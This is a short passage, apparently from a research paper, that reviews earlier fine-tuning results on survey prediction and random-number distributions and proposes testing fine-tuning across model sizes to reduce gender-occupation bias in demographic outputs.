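Researchers have fine-tuned larger models on related tasks. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama to predict survey answers, with good results on new questions. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments with random numbers, training on target probabilities reduced the error on new kinds of distribution by 24% for Qwen3-0.6B and 61% for Qwen3-14B. These results give reason to expect that fine-tuning would also work on larger models for demographic targets, but neither task required overcoming a strong link between an occupation and a gender. Running IFT on five or six sizes of one model family, with several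 random seeds and a learning rate tuned for each size, would test this directly.
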